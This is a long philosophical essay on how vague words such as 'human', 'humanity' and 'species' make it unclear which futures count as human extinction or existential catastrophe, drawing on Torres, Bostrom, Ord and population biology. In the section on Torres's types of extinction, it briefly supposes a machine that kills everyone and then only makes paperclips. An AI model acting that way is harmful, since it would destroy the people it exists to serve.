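# How the vagueness of "human", "humanity" and "civilisation" affects what counts as a catastrophe

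## What vagueness is and where it enters the study of long-term risk

People who study risks to the long-term future ask whether humanity will survive and whether civilisation could collapse for good. "Human", "humanity" and "civilisation" are what philosophers call vague words. Each has clear cases, clear non-cases, and borderline cases where competent speakers who know all the facts still cannot say whether the word applies. Two analysts can therefore expect exactly the same future and still disagree about whether it contains a catastrophe.

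In one possible future, nothing goes wrong and people go on having children for a million years. Children in every generation resemble their parents about as closely as they do now, but small changes add up until the people alive at the end differ so much from us that nobody today would call them human. Has humanity gone extinct in this future, even though no generation died out?

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, tells a version of this story in which the late descendants are wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. Anyone who equates existential disaster with the extinction of *Homo sapiens* must count this happy outcome as a disaster, which few people would do. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers evolution into a distinct species no cause for concern in itself. But agreeing that the outcome is fine does not settle whether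 humanity ended along the way, and if it did, nobody can say when.

### Borderline cases and the sorites argument

A word is vague when it has borderline cases and no sharp boundary. In a borderline case, the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the other facts. The entry *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle, from cases that are unclear only relative to some way of checking. If a boy looks neither plainly obese nor plainly not, his mother can settle the question by working out his body mass index. In the million-year case, a historian with the genome of everyone who ever lived and the complete family tree would still have no answer about some of the generations in the middle.

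The case has the form of an old puzzle, the sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits it to Eubulides of Miletus, around 400 BCE. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet a single grain is no heap. A sorites argument moves in this way, by steps too small to matter, from a clear case of a word to a clear non-case. At twenty-five years to a generation, a million years holds 40,000 generations. Let H(n) stand for "the people of generation n are human", with generation 0 alive today:

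- Starting premise: H(0).
- Step premise: for every n, if H(n), then H(n + 1).
- Conclusion: H(40,000).

The starting premise is plainly true. The step premise also looks true, since it is hard to believe that a mother could be human and her own child not. But applying it 40,000 times implies that the distant descendants are human, and by stipulation they are not, so the step premise must be rejected. In standard logic, denying it means asserting that for some n, H(n) is true and H(n + 1) is false. There would then be a last human generation, whose children would not be human. Most people find that just as hard to believe, although some philosophers accept that there is such a hidden boundary and others revise the logic to avoid it.

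Speakers can draw a sharp line for a vague word in many places without misusing it, and no single line is the right one. Each admissible line, consistent with the word's clear cases, is called a precisification. "Human" might stop applying at generation 15,000 or at 15,001, but not at generation 3, because our great-grandchildren will clearly be human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge precisifications by their simplicity, their fruitfulness and how much established usage they preserve, rather than by whether they are true. A speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. A risk analyst who fixes a cut-off for "human" has likewise made a decision and should give readers a reason for it.

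Many words are also vague in more than one dimension. "Intelligent" and "good" leave open which qualities matter and how much weight each should get, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science discusses as multidimensional vagueness. Descendants who talk and joke as we do but could not have children with us would count as human on some weightings but not others.

The borderline generations between the clearly human and the clearly non-human have no sharp boundary either. Similarly, twilight separates day from night, but nobody can say at which second twilight begins. This is higher-order vagueness, in which "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. If the boundary were sharp, some mother would be clearly human and her daughter only borderline, which is hardly more believable than a last human generation. Sceptics about higher-order vagueness point out that ordinary speakers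 never talk about borderline borderline cases. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, replies that those who call it incoherent or illusory have confused it with a different kind of nested borderline case. If Bobzien is right, a forecaster cannot contain the problem by adding an "unclear" option to the questionnaire, since people will disagree about which cases belong there.

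### Four things people confuse with vagueness

Regan, Colyvan and Burgman (2002), in *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology*, divide the uncertainties of their field into uncertainty about determinate facts and uncertainty in language. Both occur in work on long-term risk, along with disputes about values, and much of what is taken for vagueness in that work is something else.

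Some of this unclarity is ambiguity, where a word has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be sharp or vague. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, observes that most people take "human extinction" to mean the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, while many futurists count our successors as part of humanity, even wholly artificial ones. In the futurists' sense, our species could disappear without human extinction occurring. Two people who both say they oppose extinction may therefore want opposite things. They can resolve the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, but either meaning is still vague. Someone who means the species still cannot say whether generation 15,000 belongs to it, and someone who includes our successors must say how distant a successor may be.

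The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible precise meanings are close together. "Tall", for example, could mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are far apart. Even under this classification there is a practical difference, because speakers can report which meaning of "bat" they had in mind but usually had no exact cutoff in mind for "tall".

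Dependence on context is also different from vagueness. Writers on risk have no "single crisp definition" of a global catastrophic risk, as the review *Extinction of the human species* puts it, partly because the size of a loss depends on what one compares it with. The essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* gives the example of Covid, which had an economic cost of over 10 trillion dollars. World output had grown about two and a half times in twenty years, so the same loss around 2000 would have done two and a half times the proportional harm. Stating losses as a share of output corrects for this, but the boundary remains vague, just as it does for "tall for a jockey". A loss of 8 per cent of world output might still be a borderline global catastrophe.

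Ignorance of the facts is probably what people most often confuse with vagueness, because both leave them not knowing what to say. Nobody knows how severe a winter a full-scale nuclear war would bring, or how well survivors would hold out under stone-age conditions, and Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, lists both among the reasons for treating such a war as a threat to the species. Greaves describes a dictatorship that takes over the world and looks permanent. An observer writing soon afterwards cannot know whether it will last, but that uncertainty does not come from the word "permanent", and later events would settle it. Research and waiting can reduce ignorance, but they cannot resolve an absolute borderline case.

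The opposite mistake, giving up on inquiry too early, is also harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a snake's tail, which begins where the rib cage ends, although the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable. Some questions about collapse and recovery may also have answers that further inquiry would find.

People can also disagree about values, even when they agree on the facts and on what "extinct" means. Suppose a pandemic kills every human being and nothing takes our place. Humanity is then extinct on every precisification. As Torres points out, two people who both call this bad may do so for very different reasons. One has in mind the suffering and the eight billion lives cut short. The other also counts all the future people who will never exist, and may think their absence by far the greater loss. Greaves traces the dispute to theories of population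 ethics. Totalists, who judge an outcome by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, will rate early extinction as enormously bad. On "person-affecting" views, which tie what is good or bad to its effects on particular people, the verdict is much less clear. Some people think early extinction would be good on balance, because of what humans do to other animals.

Those who give great weight to the missing future people are often longtermists, who think the long-term future matters so much morally that protecting it should be among our chief priorities. Longtermism's appeal comes largely from how many people could live in the future. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that the field's dominant approach builds longtermist, utilitarian and transhumanist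 assumptions that most people do not hold into its definition of existential risk.

People often complain that terms like "existential catastrophe" are subjective, but "subjective" can refer to ignorance, values or vagueness. Bostrom uses it for probabilities that reflect people's ignorance. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because, given what people then knew, there was some "subjective probability" of disaster. The worry in *Democratising Risk* about researchers "baking their subjective assumptions into risk analyses" concerns values. Only the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the word for vagueness, describing vague meaning as subjective because it leaves room for permissible disagreement. For example, a 16-year-old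 and a 50-year-old can draw the line for "old" at different ages without either misusing the word.

Vagueness is easy to confuse with disagreement about values. Torres's 2015 essay holds that no "facts of the matter" settle what the "potential" of intelligent life is, or whether chimpanzees count as intelligent life. But when transhumanists and anarcho-primitivists disagree about potential, they disagree about what is worth achieving. The question about chimpanzees is at least partly about where a graded word stops applying, and people with identical values could still be unable to settle it.

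### The vague words in the standard definitions

Vagueness enters the study of long-term risk mainly through its definitions. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Extinction of the human species* still follows his 2013 wording, in which an existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Almost every important word in these definitions has an indeterminate boundary.

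| Word | Definition | A case with no clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| annihilate, extinction | 2002, 2013 | A population changes slowly into something else |
| Earth-originating | 2002, 2013 | Settlers from Earth and an alien species build new minds together |
| intelligent life | 2002, 2013 | Chimpanzees survive a volcanic winter that kills every human |
| premature | 2013 | Extinction comes after a hundred million good years, with more still possible |
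| permanent(ly) | 2002, 2013 | A crippled civilisation recovers after a billion years |
| drastic(ally) | 2002, 2013 | Half of what was possible is gone |
| desirable development | 2013 | A contented society never advances |
| destruction | 2013, 2020 | Very little is left, with a remote chance of recovery |
| humanity | 2020 | The descendants at generation 15,000 |
| longterm | 2020 | Prospects are good for five centuries and nil after that |
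| potential | all three | An achievement is possible but wildly improbable |

"Permanent" is precise if it literally means for ever. Torres objects that this is too strict, because the collapse of a civilisation that lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered would not count as permanent. But relaxing the word to "nearly for ever" makes it vague. "Premature" is needed because extinction is eventually inevitable, if only through the heat death of the universe, as Greaves notes. "Desirable" is both vague and evaluative, so people can disagree about what is good as well as about where to draw the line.

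Ord knows that his short definition is vague. Convergence Analysis, in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, quotes his explanation that destruction need only be nearly complete, followed by the remark "I leave the thresholds vague". The same post proposes adding "the vast majority of" before humanity's potential in the definition. This makes clear that the loss need not be total, but "vast majority" has borderline cases too. Ord also stipulates, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes elsewhere, that "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. This removes the ambiguity about whether such heirs count, but leaves open how much of a moral agent something has to be.

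Analysts usually apply such definitions by calculating expected value. They multiply the value (v) of each possible outcome by its probability (p) and add up the results: EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. If extinction now would prevent Sagan's 500 trillion future lives, then lowering its probability by one in a million saves 500 million lives in expectation, more than most other projects could save.

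Both numbers in that product depend on how we classify the million-year case. The probability of extinction depends on whether slow transformation counts as extinction. Sagan's total covers ten million years. If our descendants changed as fast as those in the example, nobody today would call the ones living in the last nine-tenths of that period human. Whether the calculation can include them depends on what "people" means.

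## "Human" as the name of a species, and successors that no longer belong to it

Many definitions of human extinction use "human" as the name of the species *Homo sapiens*. This seems to give the word a sharper meaning, because zoologists could judge our extinction as they judged the dodo's. EA Forum's *Human extinction*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, equates human extinction with the destruction of all members of the species. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes it to mean that no living members remain, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived.

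These wordings give different results in the million-year case, though they seem equivalent. Nothing destroyed the earlier generations, who had children, grew old and died like everyone before them. The word "destruction" therefore seems to exclude slow evolution. But "no living members remain" covers it if biologists would put the people alive at the end in a different species, which depends on what they mean by a species.

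### What biologists mean by a species

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, finds that most uses of "species" involve shared ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed. Biologists disagree about which of these should decide hard cases. Anagenesis, in which a lineage changes without splitting, is one of the hardest.

On the interbreeding concept, a species is a group of organisms that can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Distant generations are not alive at the same time, so comparing them means asking whether they could have had fertile children together if they had been. Each generation could do so with the next, but generation 0 and generation 40,000 perhaps could not. A similar problem arises across space with *Ensatina* salamanders in California. Their populations form a ring around the Central Valley,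 and neighbours interbreed around most of it, but where the two ends meet in the south they mostly do not. Fertility between groups also comes in degrees. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA, so their ancestors evidently had children with Neanderthals, yet many anthropologists still class Neanderthals as a separate species.

Phylogenetic concepts define a species by its place in the tree of descent. In the version that goes back to the German entomologist Willi Hennig, a species begins when a lineage splits and lasts until it splits again or dies out. Change within an unbranched lineage (anagenesis) therefore never ends a species, so generation 40,000 would still be *Homo sapiens*, however strange its members. But suppose that settlers on Mars lose contact with Earth and their descendants become a separate species. By Hennig's rule, *Homo sapiens*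 ended at the split, although the people who stayed on Earth have not changed. No risk analyst would want to call that extinction. The split also has no exact date, because contact between two populations usually dwindles over many generations.

Palaeontologists have only bones, so they mostly have to distinguish species by morphology, the form of the body. *Human Retrospective*, a mock dictionary entry that looks back on humans after their extinction, lists a brain of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, small teeth and a prominent chin. Each of these traits varies among people alive today and would change gradually in a lineage, so palaeontologists dividing that lineage into successive species would have to choose where one ends and the next begins.

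They call what happens to the earlier segment pseudoextinction. The ancestral form disappears from the fossil record but its descendants live on, as some dinosaurs live on in the birds. *Models of Extinction*, a review of mathematical models of the fossil record, notes that data on extinction dates do not separate pseudoextinction from true extinction, because they record only the date of the youngest specimen found. A palaeontologist of the far future working from such data would enter the same kind of date for *Homo sapiens* whether we had evolved into something else or died out in a nuclear winter.

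So the million-year case is not an extinction on Hennig's concept of species. On the other two concepts it probably is, but it has no definite date. The word "species" is ambiguous between several concepts, each of which is also vague.

### Where *Homo sapiens* began

The same difficulty arises in deciding which fossils mark the start of our species. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin of Homo sapiens* (Hublin and colleagues, 2017) assigned to it people who lived about 300,000 years ago, whose faces looked much like ours but whose braincases were long and low. Anyone who also requires a high, rounded braincase will prefer a later start, such as the skeleton from Omo Kibish in Ethiopia, which *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* (Vidal and colleagues, 2022) found to be at least about 230,000 years old. A strict taxonomist may prefer an even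 later date, because *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) concluded that our ancestors' braincases reached the present range of shapes only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

If a species begins when its lineage splits from its relatives, ours is much older. Geneticists usually place the split between our ancestors and those of the Neanderthals more than half a million years ago. Feng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a crushed skull from Yunxian in central China and argued that our lineage separated from its relatives over a million years ago, a date that other specialists dispute. Our species may also have had no single birthplace. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa, and Why Does It Matter?* (Scerri and colleagues, 2018) describes many African populations, sometimes isolated and sometimes mixing, in which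 modern features appeared at different times and places.

Better dates or more ancient DNA may settle the part of this dispute that comes from ignorance. But even with a complete set of skeletons, anthropologists would still have to decide how round a braincase must be to count as *Homo sapiens*. The fossils from Jebel Irhoud and Omo Kibish are some 70,000 years, or 2,800 generations, apart, and a competent anthropologist could date the start of the species to either.

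### Half a million years of possible extinction dates

The future end of the species could be at least as blurred. Suppose that in the million-year case, at 25 years to a generation, people could correctly stop applying the word "human" at any point between generation 10,000 and generation 30,000. The species could then be said to go extinct as early as 250,000 years from now or as late as 750,000. Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion people in ten million years averages 50 million births a year. At that rate, 25 trillion people would be born in the 500,000 years between those dates, and there would be no settled answer to whether any one of them was human.

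Demographers work with a different sort of date, that of the last person's death. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that our species could die out around 2359, or around 2089 if societies collapse and births stop altogether. They disagree with an earlier forecast of another 10,000 years. These numbers may be badly wrong, but they are all attempts to date the same event.

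Vagueness can make a large difference to a probability too. Suppose that every century there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone, and that evolution otherwise runs as described. After 500,000 years, at generation 20,000, the chance that such a disaster has happened is about 39 per cent. If "human" may still apply at generation 20,000, that is also the chance that humans are extinct by then. If it stopped applying at generation 15,000, the chance is 100 per cent, since either a disaster or evolution has ended the species. Two forecasters could give these different answers while agreeing about every birth and death in the period.

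If evolution keeps its usual pace, the problem doesn't affect forecasts for this century, because our great-grandchildren will be human wherever we draw the line. Torres (2023), in *The ethics of human extinction*, thinks we will inevitably evolve into a new species within a million years. That is a confident prediction about the pace of evolution, and a slower or faster pace would raise or lower the numbers above.

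Technology might make the change much faster. Gene editing can alter heritable traits directly. Rueda expects the accumulated changes to produce a new species only in the very long term, but Torres has imagined genetic engineers doing it in one or two generations. If the change took two generations, the borderline period would shrink from 500,000 years to about 25 years. The question would also become more personal, because clear humans and borderline cases would be alive at the same time and might be parents and children.

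### Good Extinction and Bad Extinction

Even if we knew exactly when the species ended, we would still need to know whether its end was a disaster. Torres argued in the 2015 essay on defining existential risk that the two usual definitions both get this wrong, in opposite directions. Bostrom's, from 2002, concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential. The other, which Torres found on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, concerns our species in particular.

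Torres calls the case described earlier, in which we slowly evolve into wiser and more altruistic beings (*Gedanken experimentus*), Good Extinction. It is a disaster under the species definition but not under Bostrom's, which is the more sensible result, since intelligent life goes on and does better than before.

In Bad Extinction, scientists copy a human mind onto a computer, and it happens to be a religious extremist's. The mind makes many copies of itself, which design increasingly intelligent minds with the same fanatical beliefs. These new minds destroy humanity, then settle the galaxy, invent marvellous things and live happily. By the species definition this is a disaster, as it surely should be. But Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and its potential is being fulfilled, at least as measured by transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond present human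 limits. Bostrom's definition therefore seems to exclude the murder of the entire human race.

Defenders of that definition could reply in two ways. They could point to Bostrom's later wording, which refers to "desirable" development, and deny that a civilisation of fanatics founded on mass murder is desirable, however happy its members. This works, but whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe then depends entirely on what "desirable" means. Alternatively, they could accept that Bad Extinction would not be an existential catastrophe, because that term covers only the loss of the long-term future, and still call it the worst crime in history. This is consistent, though few people would expect a field devoted to human survival to need such a distinction.

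Torres tentatively redefines an existential risk as one that threatens "either our current population or any future population that we care about". Good Extinction would then not count, insofar as we would be glad to become *Gedanken experimentus*, but Bad Extinction would, because we do not want murderous successors to wipe us out.

Whether the repair is circular depends on how we read "care about". If it means what people in fact care about, the repair is not circular, but it has odd results. If people today care about their grandchildren and nobody much further on, a disaster that wiped out everyone in the year 5000 would not count. Torres adds in a note that the population may be one we *would* care about if we knew of it. This helps a little, since we may never have thought about the year 5000, but some people who knew all about those distant generations might still be indifferent. To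 avoid this, we could read the phrase as "that we ought to care about", but the definition would then be circular, because we would need to know which losses would be terrible before we could use it to pick them out.

On either reading, the answer also depends on who "we" are. A transhumanist and a person who loves the species as it is could both adopt Torres's definition and reach opposite verdicts on the same genetically engineered descendants. Caring also comes in degrees, so the definition is still vague about how much we must care about generation 15,000 for its destruction to count. The repair brings the value judgement into the open, where people can argue about it, but it does not settle what "human extinction" should mean.

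### Torres's types of extinction

In later work Torres moved from repairing one definition to distinguishing at least six kinds of extinction. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines three of them. Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Final extinction also requires that we leave no successors. In normative extinction we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres explains phyletic extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new species, in the comments under *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The show notes for FUTURES Podcast's *Human Extinction*, a 2023 conversation between Torres and the sociologist Steve Fuller, add premature extinction, which comes too early by some standard. The sixth is demographic extinction,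 in which the population simply falls to zero.

An elaboration of one of Torres's examples shows how these types interact. In it, most parents begin to edit their children's genes around 2100. By 2150 the edited people, who do not age, can no longer have children with unedited people. The unedited population dwindles peacefully, and its last member dies in 2250. The edited people are conscious, kind and brilliant, but they never feel guilt.

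| Type | What has to happen | Does it happen in this case? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | The number of *Homo sapiens* falls to zero | Yes, in 2250, if nobody with edited genes still belongs to the species |
| Terminal | The number falls to zero and stays there for ever | Yes, unless someone later recreates the species from stored genomes |
| Final | *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever and leaves no successors | No |
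| Phyletic | *Homo sapiens* turns into another species | Unclear, because most families changed and the rest died out unchanged |
| Normative | The successors lack something they ought to have | Yes, if they ought to be able to feel guilt |
| Premature | The end comes before we have done something we ought to do | It depends on the task, and on whether the edited people can finish it for us |

The typology removes much of the ambiguity. Describing the edited people's world as a case of terminal but not final extinction is far more informative than saying that humanity died out. But every type is still somewhat vague. For example, the date in the first row is exact only if everyone is clearly edited or clearly unedited, and a child with three altered genes is a borderline case.

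Torres also defines "successor" too loosely. In the 2023 article, a successor is anything that "succeeds or comes after us", including a machine that kills everyone and then only makes paperclips. Torres concludes that our replacement by such a machine would be terminal and normative extinction but not final extinction. By the same standard, cockroaches that outlived us would be successors, and final extinction could hardly happen while anything was left alive. Torres presumably means a being that we produce or that takes over our role, but taking over a role is again a matter of degree.

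The normative and premature types of extinction require a value judgement as well as a boundary for "human". People who think humanity has work to finish, such as a scientific account of the universe, will call extinction premature if it comes before that work is done. According to Mantella's *La dictadura del futuro* (2026), Torres would also be sorry to see science left incomplete, but regards this as a preference and not a moral objection to extinction.

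In the Daily Nous comments, Torres used "terminal extinction" for the case in which we leave no successors, which Torres now calls "final extinction". Anyone who compares Torres's writings from different years has to check what "terminal extinction" means in each.

### Opposing extinction and wanting opposite things

Torres uses these distinctions mainly to argue that two people who both say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things. Torres's 2025 Truthdig article *A Tale of Two Extinctions* distinguishes two groups who would welcome the end of *Homo sapiens*. Efilists, a tiny movement whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards, want an end to all suffering and therefore to all life, so only final extinction would satisfy them. Others hope that better beings will replace us. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that we should "engineer our extinction" so that artificial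 creatures with better lives can use the Earth's resources. People in this second group may sincerely campaign against human extinction, because they take the phrase to mean final extinction.

Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue would call the events of 2100 to 2250 a catastrophe, while an enthusiast for posthumans would probably call them a triumph. The efilist would also be disappointed, but because the edited people still exist and can still suffer.

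How people define "humanity" affects who counts as favouring extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, discusses views on which extinction would be bad mainly because future people would not exist to create value. Torres notes that some of these views are pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only our species, because their supporters would be content, or even pleased, to see posthumans replace us. Yet these supporters seem to be extinction's firmest opponents.

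Torres also identifies a middle position, "extinction neutralism", whose holders want posthumans to exist and do not much mind what happens to *Homo sapiens* afterwards. Torres gives Toby Ord as an example, citing his remark that reaching our potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres claims that neutralism hardly differs in practice from wanting our species gone, because posthumans would see us as a drain on their resources.

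That last step is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and it does not follow from anyone's definition of "humanity". Posthumans might protect an unmodified minority, much as some countries protect small communities that live in traditional ways. A broad definition also does not show what its user hopes for. A person might include our descendants in "humanity" just to avoid classing a million years of harmless evolution as a disaster, and still be horrified by any plan to replace us. The argument shows only that some supporters of a petition or policy against "human extinction" may misunderstand the phrase.

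### Is the species itself worth caring about?

People who would accept replacement can argue that a biological species was never what mattered. Bostrom's 2013 definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*, and in a passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". If keeping the species as it is could be a catastrophe, then the species boundary cannot be what separates catastrophes from other outcomes.

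Mantella supports this with cases in which either the species or the things we value survive without the other. Mantella suspects that most people in the West would quite readily give up their membership of *Homo sapiens* if they could keep the ability to feel, think, speak and judge, particularly if they got longer or better lives in exchange. In the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, by contrast, *Homo sapiens* survives but loses its humanity. Species concepts also support the point, because they rely on ancestry, fertility and the shapes of bones, and we don't think less of a person who cannot have children or has an unusual jaw.

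This view can easily lead to favouring replacement. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that parents who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda extends this reasoning to the whole species in order to criticise the result. On the extended principle, if posthuman lives would be better than ours, and someone will live on Earth after us anyway, perhaps we ought to create posthumans and let *Homo sapiens* die out. Rueda concludes that a full programme of posthuman evolution would be ethically flawed.

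The best case for caring about the species is compatible with all of Mantella's examples. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could exchange them for something better. People who love an old building do not want developers to replace it with a finer one. Someone can feel the same about our own species without believing that it is the best possible kind of creature.

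Bernard Williams reached a similar conclusion in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) by appealing to loyalty. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who arrive and decide, after a fair examination, that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that a human tempted to agree with them should be asked which side he or she is on. Critics compare this loyalty to racism. Williams answered that we have no neutral standpoint from which to weigh ourselves against other creatures, so some attachment to the human point of view is inescapable.

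Even someone who follows Bostrom also has a cautious reason to keep the species going for now. We are not sure exactly what we value about ourselves, and we might not notice that our successors lacked it until it was too late. *Homo sapiens* is the only kind of population that we know can have it. This reason would weaken as we learned more about the alternatives.

None of these arguments requires a sharp boundary. Someone who loves the English language can accept that it has changed since Chaucer and will keep changing, and still resist a government that tried to abolish it. Similarly, attachment to *Homo sapiens* is a strong reason to object to deliberate replacement but a weak reason to object to slow evolution, even if both end with the same creatures. If that is right, whether the end of the species is a catastrophe depends partly on how it happens, and a definition based only on who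 is alive at the end is incomplete.

### What surveys can tell us

Little evidence exists about how most people would judge a successor species. Torres cites a survey in which 24 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia put the chance of humans "being wiped out" within a century at 50 per cent or more. The phrase suggests a violent end, and the result does not show what people think about replacement by a successor.

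In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was larger than the difference between the first and second. When the victims were zebras, more than 40 per cent thought so. People seem readier to see the loss of a species as a separate misfortune when the species is not their own, perhaps because human deaths draw attention to the individual victims. When the researchers described a long and wonderful future that extinction would prevent, about three quarters judged human extinction to be uniquely bad. This fits the idea that people care about what the future would contain, but the scenarios included no successors, so we cannot tell whether a wonderful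 future without *Homo sapiens* would have satisfied them.

The survey that Torres announced on Daily Nous was more direct. It had about fifty questions for philosophers, and the announcement asked what we should think if a new species of humans replaced us. The post gave no results, but its readers quickly found problems with the wording. One asked whether "a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" meant good in itself or better than a world with humans in it. Two others argued about whether people who live for ever in heaven are still human. One took "human" to be a biological category and doubted that eternal life would be a biologically human life. The other replied that, according to Christianity, humans are made for eternal life.

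## "Humanity" as more than the people alive

People who agreed about which creatures are human could still disagree about what humanity is. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns takes a simple definition from the Cambridge English Dictionary: humanity is all living human beings. On this definition, humanity dies out when the last *Homo sapiens* dies.

But philosophers often talk as if humanity were more than the people alive. Ord writes that "it is not the human that is remarkable, but humanity", and he worries about the destruction of "our potential". Finneron-Burns remarks that this can hardly mean her own potential, because she was forty when she wrote the paper, expected to live about another forty-three years, and doubted that she would make a scientific discovery or sing at the Royal Opera House. Humanity in Ord's sense is more like an orchestra, which can continue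 after all its current players have died.

### How humanity could end before people do

Finneron-Burns argues against the simple definition by imagining worlds in which people are still alive but humanity seems to be over. In one, Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves so few survivors, perhaps one man and one woman, that they can never rebuild the population, though they can just about feed themselves and have children. The species has lost its prospects, along with any hope of further science or culture. Finneron-Burns doubts that people who work on existential risk would be satisfied to hear that a few happy people had survived, although a totalist would say that a few good lives are better than none. She concludes that humanity is over, even though humans are not extinct.

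On her view, then, two people are too few and eight billion are enough. In a footnote, she compares asking where the line falls to asking how many grains make a heap, and takes the lack of a clear answer as evidence that the simple definition "lacks much useful meaning". This seems to blame the wrong definition. Under the simple one, humanity lasts as long as anybody is alive, so the line falls at zero. The line becomes vague when there must be enough people to carry on something larger than themselves, which she requires when she judges that two are too few.

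In the Stupid Virus thought experiment, an infection spreads around the world and takes away people's ability to reason, without necessarily killing anyone. Those infected are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer manage complex language, art, music or science, and Finneron-Burns concludes that humans continue while humanity does not. This is easy to accept because the case is so extreme. If people instead lost their abilities gradually over many years, starting with quantum physics, then algebra, then writing and finally grammar, humanity would not end in any particular year. Even the rough date would depend on which losses we counted most heavily, since people might forget all their science and still compose songs. Writing cannot be essential to humanity, because our species did without it for nearly all of its history.

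In the Hell on Earth scenario, people survive with their intelligence intact but no longer flourish. Everyone has a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would deny that humanity had survived. It is unclear how bad the lives must be, and how many people must live them, before humanity counts as not having survived. A government might make 99 per cent of people miserable and leave the rest in luxury, or it might give everybody a life that is awful on most days and bearable on others.

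### How many people are enough?

Scientists have tried to put a number on the boundary only for Last Man Standing. Biologists use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest population that has a given chance of lasting for a given time. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011) explain in *Minimum viable populations* that somebody has to choose both the chance and the time. Shaffer, whose 1981 paper introduced the concept, required a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and chose those figures "tentatively and arbitrarily". Later biologists have mostly used a 95 per cent chance over 50 to 100 years. A minimum viable population is therefore one way of making "enough" precise, and two biologists with different standards will get different numbers for the same animals.

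For humans, many of the estimates come from people who plan voyages to other stars, because the crew of a ship that travels for centuries without taking on passengers is in much the same position as an isolated band of survivors. *World ships* (2020) reviews this work, beginning with a simulation by the anthropologist John Moore. It recommends a number between the small crew proposed in *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) and the large one proposed in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith, 2014). The highest estimate is more than 500 times the lowest.

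| Estimate | People needed | Method | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 80–150 | Simulation of ageing, mating and death, based on hunter-gatherer bands | A crew avoids inbreeding for a few centuries |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 100 simulated voyages for each size of crew, with strict rules about births and inbreeding | Every simulated crew lasts 6,300 years |
| *World ships* | About 1,000 in each of several "villages" | Comparison of earlier models with early farming villages | The crew stays healthy and keeps a workable culture |
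| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Population genetics and comparison with other vertebrates | The crew is healthy after five generations and a severe catastrophe |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Smith expects a disaster sooner or later on a ship that people can't escape, and wants a large, healthy population to arrive. He also told Live Science that a few hundred people could probably survive for many centuries. These answers are compatible, because a group that is likely to survive may still not be safe. Other disagreements are about facts. Moore relied on the long survival of small hunter-gatherer bands, but *World ships* objects that such bands always found some of their partners in neighbouring groups.

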